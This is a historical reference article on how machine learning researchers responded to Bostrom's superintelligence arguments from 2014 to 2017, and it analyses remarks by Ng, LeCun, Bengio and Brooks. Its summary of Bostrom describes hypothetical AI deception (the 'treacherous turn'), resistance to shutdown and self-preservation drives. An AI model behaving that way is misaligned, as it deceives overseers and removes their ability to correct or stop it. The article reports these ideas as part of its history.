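# Why machine learning researchers dismissed early arguments about AI risk, 2014–2017

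## What were machine learning researchers responding to?

In 2014 and 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several famous people from outside computer science warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day endanger humanity. A number of well-known researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, dismissed the warnings. The most widely remembered remark came from Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about such a danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, quotes the remark but attributes it only to a "leading researcher".

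A fair reading of these remarks depends on what the researchers were responding to. A few had read Bostrom's book, but others, probably most, were responding to a tweet, a sentence of Stephen Hawking's or a reporter's question about killer robots.

### The argument in the book

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied very large and very long-term dangers. His *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It discusses what might follow human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Writers of the period also called this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He warns that it could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human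 extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book chapter by chapter in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). The book's core argument has five steps.

1. Human-level AI would probably not be the last stop. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at intellectual work could design a better machine, and that one a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good named this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.
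2. The first project to get there might end up far ahead of everybody else. Software has advantages that brains lack, since its owners can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. With a big enough lead the system could get its way across the whole world, whatever it was aiming at.
3. Being intelligent does not settle what one aims at. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Brundage's illustration is an agent as able as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass.
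4. Agents with very different goals have reason to want some of the same things along the way. Bostrom's name for this is the instrumental convergence thesis. Whatever an agent is after, it will usually get more of it by staying in existence, by keeping its goal intact and by acquiring resources.
5. A superintelligence would therefore probably destroy humanity as a side effect, without malice, unless its designers had given it a goal that was truly good for people. Nobody yet knew how to specify such a goal.

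In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an interview that the Oxford Martin School republished, Bostrom (2014) gave his standard example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might get rid of people because they could switch it off, and it might also have a use for the atoms in their bodies.

Bostrom's argument against relying on tests to show that a machine is safe is what he calls the treacherous turn. A weak system with bad goals has every reason to cooperate while people can still stop it, so good behaviour in the laboratory is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. Pulling the plug would also fail, because a capable agent would foresee the attempt and guard against it. The relevant pages of the book are available as Manchester University's *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*.

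Informed readers doubted the first two steps most openly. Brundage reports that the economist Robin Hanson could not see how one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world, because he thought intelligence was made up of many separate skills, with no single place to improve it. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and how fast it improves. Brundage thought Bostrom had shown that an intelligence explosion was worth studying but had hardly settled whether one would happen.

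None of the five steps includes a date. When an interviewer asked how long people had, Bostrom answered that nobody knows. He cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by mid-century, and he thought experts were, if anything, too sure that it would come by a given date. In the combined surveys in his book, experts gave a 90 percent chance that it would arrive by 2075. Bostrom objected that this left too little room for much later dates, including 2100 and beyond. He states on the book's first page that he is not writing about "exponential growth" or the singularity, the idea of runaway technological change that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made popular. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the history of long-range technology forecasts, likewise describes Bostrom as rejecting Kurzweil's kind of argument and using expert surveys instead.

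The case for starting research early rested on how hard it looked to make advanced AI safe. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit working on that problem, made this argument in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin at once because making such systems safe would probably take several decades, as dealing with climate change does. A month later, MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* argued that it would be little comfort to learn that human-level AI was 200 years away if safe human-level AI was 250 years away.

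A reader could understandably think that Bostrom had called the danger near. He says that human-level AI has a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, and that superintelligence might follow soon after. That would be soon after human-level AI, whose arrival date is unknown, and readers can easily miss this qualification. MIRI complained that even the philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Bostrom's book, summarised it as a warning that computers as intelligent as people were coming soon.

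### The public warnings

Most people learned of Bostrom's book through someone more famous than him. The public statements by well-known figures began in 2014 with an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (whose own version of the argument later mattered a good deal to researchers), and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the creation of AI might be the last great event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller quote the line in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a recent posting of their survey paper from those years.

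On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet that day he said he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but thought it increasingly probable that they were. In late October he spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over*, he called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and wanted governments to begin regulating it.

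Hawking's best-known sentence followed on 2 December 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about the new version of the software he used to speak, which contained a basic form of AI.

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, through the Future of Life Institute, which also published an open letter that many AI researchers signed. On 28 January, in a public question session on Reddit, a user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. His answer, which Manchester University's *Bill Gates on the dangers of A.I* quotes in full, was mild. He said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent,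 which should be good if people managed it well. Some decades after that, he said, AI would be strong enough to be a concern, and he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

Russell was the only person in this sequence who worked on AI. Gates spoke of a timescale of decades, and Hawking gave no date. Of the three celebrities, only Musk pointed his audience to Bostrom's book, and his language was the least like Bostrom's.

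### What AI could do at the time

The researchers who responded to these warnings knew their own systems, which in 2014 were impressive at some tasks. The excitement was about deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses neural networks. These networks have many layers of simple computing units, and they adjust the strength of the connections between units as they process examples. One such network at Google had learned to recognise cats in video stills without anyone labelling the pictures. The technique was spreading fast. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an August 2014 interview with Bostrom, describes it moving from Google to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter. Google also bought the London company DeepMind that year for a reported $400 million.

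Bostrom gave a sober account of the state of the art in 2014. Face recognition worked well enough for automated border gates, and machine translation was imperfect but useful. No system had common sense or understood language as an adult does, and researchers suspected that solving either problem would more or less mean solving human-level AI. He wrote that essentially every system in use was narrow, meaning that it did one kind of thing. Programs for the board game Go played like very strong amateurs, and he guessed that at the current pace they might beat the world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, in March 2016, but it was still a narrow system that could only play Go.

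So Bostrom and his critics hardly disagreed about present systems, which weakens much of the commentary that followed. Brundage complained about op-eds that tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing the limitations of current AI, even though Bostrom had already acknowledged those limitations in his book and argued for research anyway.

### The critics, and how reporters reached them

Five people recur in the coverage, but strictly speaking only three of them, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, were the machine learning researchers of the popular account. Ng had founded Google Brain, the project behind the cat network, and was by then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. LeCun directed AI research at Facebook and taught at New York University, and his work led to one widely used type of neural network. Bengio headed the machine learning laboratory at the University of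 Montreal and, like LeCun, is considered a pioneer of deep learning. The other two were Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Oren Etzioni, a University of Washington professor who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. Etzioni worked on AI broadly and had no special stake in deep learning.

Some of the researchers were answering reporters' questions, and few had set out to review a philosophy book. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) shows most clearly how the quotations came about. The reporter Erik Sofge published it within days of Gates's Reddit session. He had already written to several researchers for a print story, and says he chose them for their work in the field, not for their published opinions. He asked LeCun whether companies were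 taking steps to keep AI from running amok. He asked Bengio whether AI research was inherently dangerous and whether superintelligence was inevitable, and also asked him about Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Sofge surrounded the answers with references to an "A.I. panic" and a war with killer machines. LeCun was kinder to Musk than the article was, and called the comparison exaggerated but also misinterpreted.

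The shorter print version, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, ran in the March 2015 issue. It said that an "imminent robot uprising" was not a threat and that Musk had predicted AI would "soon" be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, though Musk's tweet does not include the word "soon".

Other outlets made similar changes. Defense One ran Musk's tweet about AI under the headline *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* described Bostrom's book as one that "involves a robot uprising", and the news agency AFP likened Hawking's scenario to the *Terminator* films (Space Daily, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race*, 2014). Given this coverage, a researcher called by a journalist that winter would reasonably have talked about robots.

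In March 2015, Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, published in *Fortune*, cited five experts against the warnings of Gates, Hawking and Musk. Two of the five were not discussing the warnings. The economist David Autor wrote about how far machines can replace human labour, and the ethicist Deborah Johnson about who is responsible when a military drone picks its own targets. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, did address the fear, which he took to be one of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us". Two months later *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted Littman's sentence with others from Etzioni, LeCun and Ng as the verdict of the real experts on "killer AI". Etzioni's statement was directed at the "popular dystopian vision of AI". Ng's was about sentience and consciousness,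 on which Bostrom's argument does not depend.

Some responses did address Bostrom's book. Bengio told Sofge that intelligence might run into a wall because the difficulty of problems can grow exponentially, so machines might become as smart as people and know more without ever becoming superintelligent. This challenges the first step of Bostrom's argument, and Brundage treated it as a serious reply. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor, responded directly to the book in *review of superintelligence* (2016). He objected that Bostrom defines superintelligence as a capability that dominates human intelligence but leaves intelligence undefined, which makes the premises hard to pin down. Brooks also wrote his own piece, the blog post "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat", but it set out to calm a fear of machines that are "intentionally evil to us".

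Bostrom and his allies pointed this out early. In the September 2014 interview, Bostrom explained that his concern had "nothing in particular to do with robotics" and that films favour entertaining scenarios over likely ones. Muehlhauser wrote in a list of corrections for the World Economic Forum that the case for concern does not assume human-level AI is coming soon, and that nobody expects it to "wake up" and turn malicious. MIRI added in January 2015 that critics were confusing existing narrow systems with the general ones Bostrom wrote about. It also claimed that most researchers were hearing the argument second-hand, and that some had seen only "melodramatic headlines and tweets".

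These parties had an interest in claiming that the critics had never encountered the real argument. MIRI gave no figures for how many researchers had read the book. It also acknowledged that most of the coverage had been surprisingly thoughtful, which seems at odds with the rest of the complaint. Some of what the press printed came from Musk himself, including the demon, the nuclear comparison and the phrase "increasingly probable."

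## How can an objection to the argument be told from an objection to the person making it?

MIRI blamed second-hand reports and melodramatic headlines for much of the dismissal. If that was right, a respected colleague could have persuaded the critics by explaining the same argument plainly. But if the critics understood the argument well enough and thought it wrong or premature, hearing it from someone else would have made little difference. Many of their remarks object to both the argument and the people making it, so each sentence has to be classified separately.

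### A way of sorting the remarks

The following scheme is this reference's own. An objection to substance is a reason to think the claim false, or not worth acting on now, whoever makes it. There are three kinds:

- **Timing:** dangerous AI is too distant, or too unlike present systems, to work on now.
- **Mechanism:** powerful AI would not act against people, or people could easily control it.
- **Other harms matter more:** the danger may be real, but something nearer, such as lost jobs, deserves the attention first.

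An objection is about presentation if a better-placed or calmer speaker could remove it by making the same argument. It may concern the speaker's credentials (Hawking was a physicist, not a machine learning researcher), the venue (a tweet instead of a journal), the style (demons and paperclips instead of mathematics) or the alarmed tone.

An objection to the argument would still apply if a leading AI researcher made the same claim calmly in a technical paper. "Human-level AI is centuries away" would still apply, but "He has never written a line of code" would not, because it is about the person making the claim.

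The test does not always give a clear answer. A researcher might complain, for example, that nobody has stated a problem he could work on. His objection is to the substance of the argument, because a paper that satisfied him would do so by adding new content, namely the missing problem. It can look like an objection to presentation because a good technical paper might satisfy him completely.

A remark about someone's credentials can also imply an argument. "He has never built one of these systems" may be short for "anyone who had built one would know how far off this is". If the speaker also gives the longer version, that is the one to judge.

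The hardest remarks to classify attack a claim Bostrom never made, usually that machines will wake up and turn malicious. No researcher's authority would make that claim more likely, so the remark passes the test as an objection to substance, but it doesn't address any of Bostrom's five steps. The speaker may have picked up the claim from a headline, in which case the presentation of the argument contributed to its dismissal.

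The closest published scheme to this one is in Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which sorts about 35 objections into six groups: priorities, technical, AI safety, ethical, biased and miscellaneous. Much of the list fits easily into the scheme above. "Too Far", which he puts under priorities, and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today", which he puts under AI safety, are both timing objections. "We can Always just Turn it Off" is a mechanism objection, and "Something Else is More Important" is a priority objection.

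His "biased" group is harder to classify because it mixes objections with guesses about why people object. The objections include a complaint about credentials, that safety researchers do not write code, and an argument from numbers, that most AI researchers are not worried. One of the guesses is that researchers have an aversion to anything resembling the *Terminator* films. Objections and guesses about their causes need different evidence, so the scheme here separates them.

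Yampolskiy also writes as an advocate. He compares scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial and thinks an intelligent person could hardly study the best literature and stay unconvinced. This assumes that the unconvinced had not studied it, which is the point in dispute.

He reports that some senior researchers complained about a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried that publishing it might harm funding for AI research. The paper was already technical, so a technical format did not remove their complaint, yet the complaint is no reason to think the paper wrong. This kind of worry does not fit well into a division between objections to the argument and objections to the person, because it is a motive for keeping quiet.

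Stuart Russell has described how technical audiences respond when someone first explains the risk to them. By his account, some listeners deny that the problem is real. Some accept it but say it is unsolvable, less important than other things or better left unmentioned, and others offer an instant solution. Nearly all of these responses, which come from people hearing the case in person, address the argument rather than the person making it. Russell was giving his impression, though, and did not count responses.

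### Ng's interview, sentence by sentence

Ng's Mars remark is a good example because people quote it as a put-down of Musk and Hawking. He made it in an interview with the news site Fusion, now available on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. A post with the same title on the robotics site Robohub (Siegel, 2015) linked to the interview on 27 February 2015, so the interview appeared no later than that.

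| Passage | Whose words | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Musk and Hawking are "not intimately familiar with today's technologies" | The reporter's | Credentials |
| There is no "realistic path" from today's software to software that turns evil | Ng's | Timing |
| Most people he talks to do not think the field is on the path to sentience and consciousness | Ng's | Substance, wrong target |
| Human-level AI needs "significantly different algorithms and ideas" | Ng's | Timing |
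| He does not work on evil AI for the reason he does not work on overpopulation on Mars | Ng's | Timing |
| Some AI may turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but "I don't know how to productively work on that" | Ng's | Timing |
| The effect on jobs is the bigger worry | The reporter's paraphrase of Ng | Other harms matter more |

The only complaint about the people making the argument comes from the reporter, who also supplies the weariness and the facepalm that make Ng seem like an expert putting up with amateurs. Ng never mentions Musk or Hawking in the sentences the reporter quotes. He comes closest to appealing to his own authority when he begins an answer with "For those of us shipping AI technology", but he then gives a reason, that he sees no path from the present work to the feared result. The reporter also weakens the contrast between insiders and outsiders by noting that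 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

Ng gave the most detailed argument in the interview when the reporter asked whether he foresaw sentient AI after 40 more years of faster computers. He replied that English-to-Chinese translation systems had already processed nearly all the parallel text in the two languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn by a very different algorithm. If so, more data and faster chips will not close the gap without a new idea.

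The reporter complained that Ng had not answered the question. In a way Ng had answered a better one, since he talked about human-level AI instead of sentience. But the translation example is evidence about what is missing, and it gives little indication of how long the missing idea will take to arrive. Ng needed separate support for "hundreds of years" and did not give it.

In the interview, Ng disagrees with Bostrom about when the problem will come and whether anyone can usefully start on it now. He does not object to the mechanism by claiming that a powerful AI would be harmless or easy to switch off. He allows that one might turn evil some day, and he says that creativity will not always be beyond computers.

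### How the remark changed

Ng had already been making the argument about jobs for some weeks, though the reports don't mention him comparing the risk to problems on Mars. Hof (2015) reported in *Now, Even Artificial Intelligence Gurus Fret That AI Will Steal Our Jobs* that Ng called superintelligence "a distraction" at two conferences in the last week of January 2015. His reason was again that machines that truly think and have motives of their own are far off. Ng said the United States took 200 years to go from 98 percent of its workers in farming to 2 percent, which left time to retrain farmers' descendants, whereas self-driving cars might put five million truck drivers out of work much faster. So the line about jobs in the Fusion interview, although only a paraphrase, agrees with what Ng had said in his own words.

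According to the abstract of Ng's March 2015 keynote, published by insideHPC (2015), the talk would separate hype from reality in a field that people had linked to "everything from world peace to evil killer robots". *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (2023), a blog post, gives another wording of his remarks from 2015, in which he allows that a race of killer robots could exist in the far future and distinguishes intelligence from sentience before bringing up Mars.

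In December 2015 he took the joke further at a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, wrote that he moved the overpopulation from Mars to Alpha Centauri, while Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, remembered a comparison with the difficulties of travelling there. He also made an argument about forecasting, and said that although safety research was not for him, he was "actually glad" that other people were studying the ethical side of AI. Krakovna and Conn both wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which wanted more safety research and had some interest in reporting agreement. Still, they describe the same concession in different words.

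Ng repeated part of that concession on 9 March 2016, the day after AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, quotes him as having no objection to committees that study killer robots, so long as he did not have to sit on one. In the Fusion interview, he had used the Mars comparison to explain why he did not work on the problem. Now he said that "worrying about killer robots today" was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which judges other people's worrying as well as his own use of time.

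Ng wrote the harshest version himself, in a Quora answer while he was at Baidu. In the copy that HuffPost republished, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity* argues that fears of evil killer AI are already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom". This is hard to reconcile with his being glad that others do the research, unless he meant to distinguish researchers from politicians, which he does not say. His best technical reason, in the same answer, is that nearly all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people must label the examples first. Everybody hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels, he adds, but nobody could predict when it would come. In January 2017 he gave Fortune (2017) a similar rule of thumb, that AI could probably take over a mental task if a person can do it in less than a second.

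By March 2017 the jobs argument had become an accusation. In a talk at Stanford's business school, reported by Lynch (2017), Ng said that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious issue of job displacement, and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it. This version comes closest to an objection to the people making the argument about AI risk, because it concerns how they use that argument, though it isn't directed at Musk or anyone else by name. The claim that lost jobs matter more doesn't depend on the accusation.

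In his 2017 book on the future of AI, Max Tegmark calls people with this view "techno-skeptics". They expect that AI able to redesign itself is centuries away, and conclude that nobody needs to worry about it now. The label fits Ng's remarks about dates but not his remark about not knowing what to work on, which someone could believe even while expecting human-level AI fairly soon.

### Replies to the Mars analogy

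According to Krakovna, Ng had argued that predictions more than five years ahead are worthless because even superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, can't make useful ones. Murray Shanahan, who chaired the panel on human-level AI at the NIPS symposium, replied directly to this argument that somebody that uncertain can't rule out general AI in 20 years either. I think this is the best of the replies because it needs only Ng's own premise and also counts against his "hundreds of years".

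It does not show that general AI is likely in 20 years, and Ng could still answer that not knowing the date doesn't give anyone a problem to research.

Another reply is that AI safety may need more lead time than Martian overcrowding. A Martian colony would fill up slowly and visibly, and people already know roughly how to deal with crowding, so waiting would do no harm. Yampolskiy, like MIRI, answers the "Too Far" argument by saying that safety may take longer than the AI itself. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, the danger from AI would not be visible as it grew. The analogy therefore works only for someone who already rejects both points. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, made a milder case at the symposium. Conn reports that he thought AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and wanted people to start on the technical, social and legal questions before they needed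 the answers.

Many AI researchers are trying to build human-level AI, whereas nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars, which was Ng's comparison. Yampolskiy quotes Russell, who likened researchers who deny that their field will succeed to a bus driver who steers all of humanity towards a cliff and promises that the fuel will run out first. This only partly applies to Ng, who expected the field to succeed eventually but thought the danger was very far off.

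The replies are weakest on the sentence about not knowing how to work on the problem productively. On LessWrong, a forum where many people took Bostrom's argument seriously, readers discussed the interview in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). One commenter thought the sentence was accurate even for someone who had looked into the issue, but objected that Mars is a case where the work would be plainly pointless, so the analogy skips the question of whether slow, uncertain work might still be worth doing. Yampolskiy answers the claim that safety work cannot begin yet by citing the many publications on AI safety, a good number of them his own. These show that people can write papers on the subject, but not that the results will apply to the machines somebody eventually builds. In early 2015, a machine learning researcher had fair grounds to doubt that they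 would.

### Stated reasons, held reasons and causes

A researcher's reasons may differ from the ones he gives a reporter, and there is at least a hint that Ng had reasons besides his technical argument. When he shared the Fusion interview on Google+, he wrote that enough thoughtful researchers, including Bengio and LeCun, had criticised the hype that he hoped "we can finally lay that argument to rest" (quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*). The comment relies on the critics' standing, and it reads as though he wanted a distracting subject to go away.

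In another exchange copied into the same discussion, an interviewer from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum told LeCun that researchers were extremely dismissive of the singularity in private but much more temperate in public, and asked whether this was because powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. LeCun neither confirmed nor denied this. He talked about having to be honest with funders, employers, colleagues and the public, and about how hype made life harder for serious scientists. If the interviewer was right, some researchers thought less of the idea than their published remarks suggest. However, the question was about Kurzweil's singularity, not Bostrom's argument.

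Yampolskiy suspects that self-interest plays a part. He argues that people whose salary, reputation and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that it may be unsafe, and that some fear talk of risk will bring regulation or another "AI winter", a collapse in funding like those the field had been through before. He infers this mostly from the researchers' position, and the same reasoning could be used against anyone whose career depends on the danger being real. Ng, as chief scientist of a search company, fits the description. Yet he used the same interviews and talks to warn that AI would put large numbers of people out of work, and in 2016 he proposed a basic income to reduce the harm. He would probably not have raised that subject if his main concern had been to protect AI's reputation.

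A researcher may sincerely object to an argument but have ignored it for another reason. He might believe that human-level AI is centuries off and have ignored Bostrom's book because he was busy, or because nobody he respected had mentioned it. The way to find out is to change one thing and see whether he behaves differently. Something close to that happened to Ng at the NIPS symposium, which took place at a machine learning conference and where one of the people making the case was a leading AI researcher who spoke without alarm. The programme in *Algorithms Among Us*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists Ng on an evening panel about research priorities with Bostrom and Legg.

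Ng joined the discussion, gave his arguments and welcomed other people's research, but the timing objection, or a lack of interest, kept him from wanting to do any himself. He was friendlier there than in the Quora answer, though that may have been due as much to the people he was with as to the argument. He is also only one researcher, and having already taken a public position, he was especially unlikely to change his mind on a stage. Finding out what kept the rest of the field away would require the same comparison across many researchers, most of whom reporters never contacted.

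## Which remarks said dangerous AI was too far off to work on?

Ng's joke about Mars is the best-known form of the timing objection, but three others argued it at more length: Yann LeCun in a Reddit Q&A in May 2014, Rodney Brooks in an essay that November, and Yoshua Bengio in an interview in January 2016. All three thought dangerous AI was a long way off. Brooks added that nobody could forecast when it would arrive and that worrying about it was a waste of time. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, someone who expects human-level AI in a century might still see useful work to do now.

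### What Brooks thought was missing

Brooks made his case in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on the website of his company, Rethink Robotics, and copied in full on Robohub. He thought the alarm came from mistaking fast progress in one part of AI for progress in all of it. Deep learning could pick out video stills that had cats in them, but the network did not know what makes something a cat, or that cats and dogs are more alike than either is like a salamander. It could not explain its answers or work out what would follow if one were wrong, and it had no goals of its own.

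He also took examples from his own products. The Roomba, he wrote, perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world. It starts work on a schedule, backs away from stairs, and circles over a spot when it detects the sound of dirt in its suction system, but it treats a person like any other obstacle and does not know that houses exist. Researchers had tried for decades to give machines such background knowledge. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing out common sense as millions of logical sentences, but no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from them.

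Brooks did not expect faster computers to fill the gap. He gave the example of winged aircraft, which had been flying for over a century before one landed on a branch as birds do. That advance came mostly from working out the equations for how a wing stalls, and extra computing power only helped. He wanted to see a simulated worm brain that produced all of a worm's behavior before he would take seriously the idea of simulating a human cortex within 50 years.

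Rodney Brooks argued that to be successfully malevolent, a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and a good enough understanding of human beings to outwit them. He thought each of these was much harder than getting a winged vehicle to land on a tree branch, and expected the work to take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". With spectacular luck, he wrote, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

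Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, described how he thought people came to overrate machines. A person who says a photograph shows a baby with a stuffed toy can also point to the baby, pick it up and feed it. People assume something similar about a program that prints the same label. But the program has no knowledge of how a baby's parts fit together, and Brooks thought a grotesque collage of them could fool it. This explains well why the impressive demonstrations of 2014 were weak evidence that human-level AI was close, but it doesn't show how far away it was.

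### LeCun and Bengio on the same question

LeCun's Reddit session took place on 15 May, according to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, about two months before Bostrom's book came out. One user asked him whether it was premature or worthwhile to spend time on Friendly AI, the effort led by MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky to design AI with goals that are good for people. LeCun answered that machines intelligent enough to present an existential risk were "very, very far" off, so there was time to think about how to deal with them. In the same answer, he said that people had to take the problem very seriously, as they had with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

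Replying to a different question, LeCun said that AI would not arrive out of the blue, and that gradual progress would give people time to find the right response. His argument depends on gradual progress at least as much as on dangerous AI being far off. Like the Mars analogy, it fails if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, a possibility he did not address.

LeCun's evidence that AI was far off resembled Brooks's. He listed learning from language and video, combining deep learning with reasoning, and unsupervised learning among the field's unsolved problems. Ng said everybody hoped for a breakthrough in unsupervised learning, which is learning without labels, and LeCun said few researchers believed they had a good way of doing it. But LeCun's dates were much nearer than Brooks's. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which he wrote that any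 risk of an "AI Apocalypse" was at least "another few decades" off. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reports a similar estimate for human-level AI. Bostrom gave human-level AI a fair chance of arriving by mid-century, so he and LeCun may have had nearly the same date in mind and disagreed about whether a few decades was a long time.

LeCun was less clear about what to do in the meantime. He told IEEE Spectrum that nobody could say "never", but that some things were too far off to worry about yet. According to one viewer's notes on a video, he agreed with Musk that important issues would come up once human-level AI was near. According to the same notes, he wanted people to talk about the risk but not act on it, partly because he thought the public already overestimated it.

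In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), MIT Technology Review's AI editor asked Bengio whether AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control. Bengio said that nobody built AI that way "these days". He said that a learning program acquired information slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in specialised ways, and that the algorithms were nothing like little viruses that program themselves. He thought the field was missing something big, because people still had to label the training images, sometimes pixel by pixel, and neither people nor animals learn like that. He also disliked the story in which somebody in a garage has one amazing idea and AI follows.

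According to the magazine's subtitle, people who worried were misunderstanding the state of computer science. Bengio's position was milder. When Knight suggested that the eventual consequences were still worth thinking about now, Bengio said "Absolutely", and added that for the foreseeable future he was more worried about military misuse, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He objected on timing and priorities, but he did not tell anyone to stop studying the long-term danger, which he later came to take much more seriously.

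### Was human-level AI distant?

Bostrom's side did not dispute the list of missing abilities. MIRI called Brooks's point about aircraft and computing power entirely correct, and had said in November 2014 that it did not think AI progress was exponential. The two sides disagreed about how to get from that list to an estimate in years, which requires knowing how hard each missing ability is to develop.

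Researchers were trying to give deep learning a sense of how objects fit together in space. Brooks admitted that neither he nor they knew how hard this would be, how long it would take or whether the approach would reach a dead end. He also recalled that the field took thirty years to get from backpropagation, the training method behind deep learning, to deep learning itself, and that many researchers along the way had been sure backpropagation had no future. He told this story to show how slow and uncertain research is, but it also shows that experts can be confidently pessimistic about a method that later succeeds.

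The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who was as dismissive of the AI danger as anyone, argued in Edge's *The Myth Of AI* that someone who is accelerating cannot conclude that he will arrive soon unless he knows how far he has to go. Lanier was arguing against believers in exponential progress, but someone who doesn't know the distance can't conclude that he will arrive late, either. Years later, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a related complaint in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*. He found remarks about what AI cannot do trivial if they concerned the present, and "undefended" if they concerned the next 30 years or so.

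In 2016, Bengio said he would credit a machine with understanding language when it could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, and that the field was still far from this. The FastML page with LeCun's 2014 answers now has a chatbot for discussing the article, which runs on a language model from LeCun's former employer. Such chatbots do roughly what Bengio asked for, though critics still argue over whether they understand anything. Eight or nine years could count as "far", but it is much shorter than the centuries Brooks had in mind.

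Brooks's estimate was also for a machine that wanted to harm people, understood them deeply and could handle objects better than they can. A machine that could outwit people without hating them would be enough for Bostrom's argument and might arrive sooner, but Brooks gave no separate estimate for it. Even so, the abilities that AI still lacked were good reason to think no such machine would appear within a few years.

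### Could anybody forecast it?

Brooks based his argument that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive on a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whom he placed at MIRI. They had collected 95 such predictions since 1950. Experts' predictions did not differ from those of non-experts, and both groups tended to predict that it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", then told everybody to relax because the next 30 years would at best produce AI on the level of a lizard.

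Sotala noticed the jump and commented on the post that people who cannot date human-level AI should avoid confidence in both directions, much as Murray Shanahan later argued against Ng. Rob Bensinger, whom Muehlhauser lists as the writer of MIRI's reply to Brooks, developed the point with an example from aviation. A well-informed person in 1850 knew of many failed flying machines and had reason to doubt that anyone would fly within 60 years, but had no good reason to say that flight was centuries away, since not knowing how to do something is different from knowing that it can't be done. Bensinger granted that people in 2015 might instead be in the position of someone in 1750, when the Wright brothers' flight was still about 150 years away.

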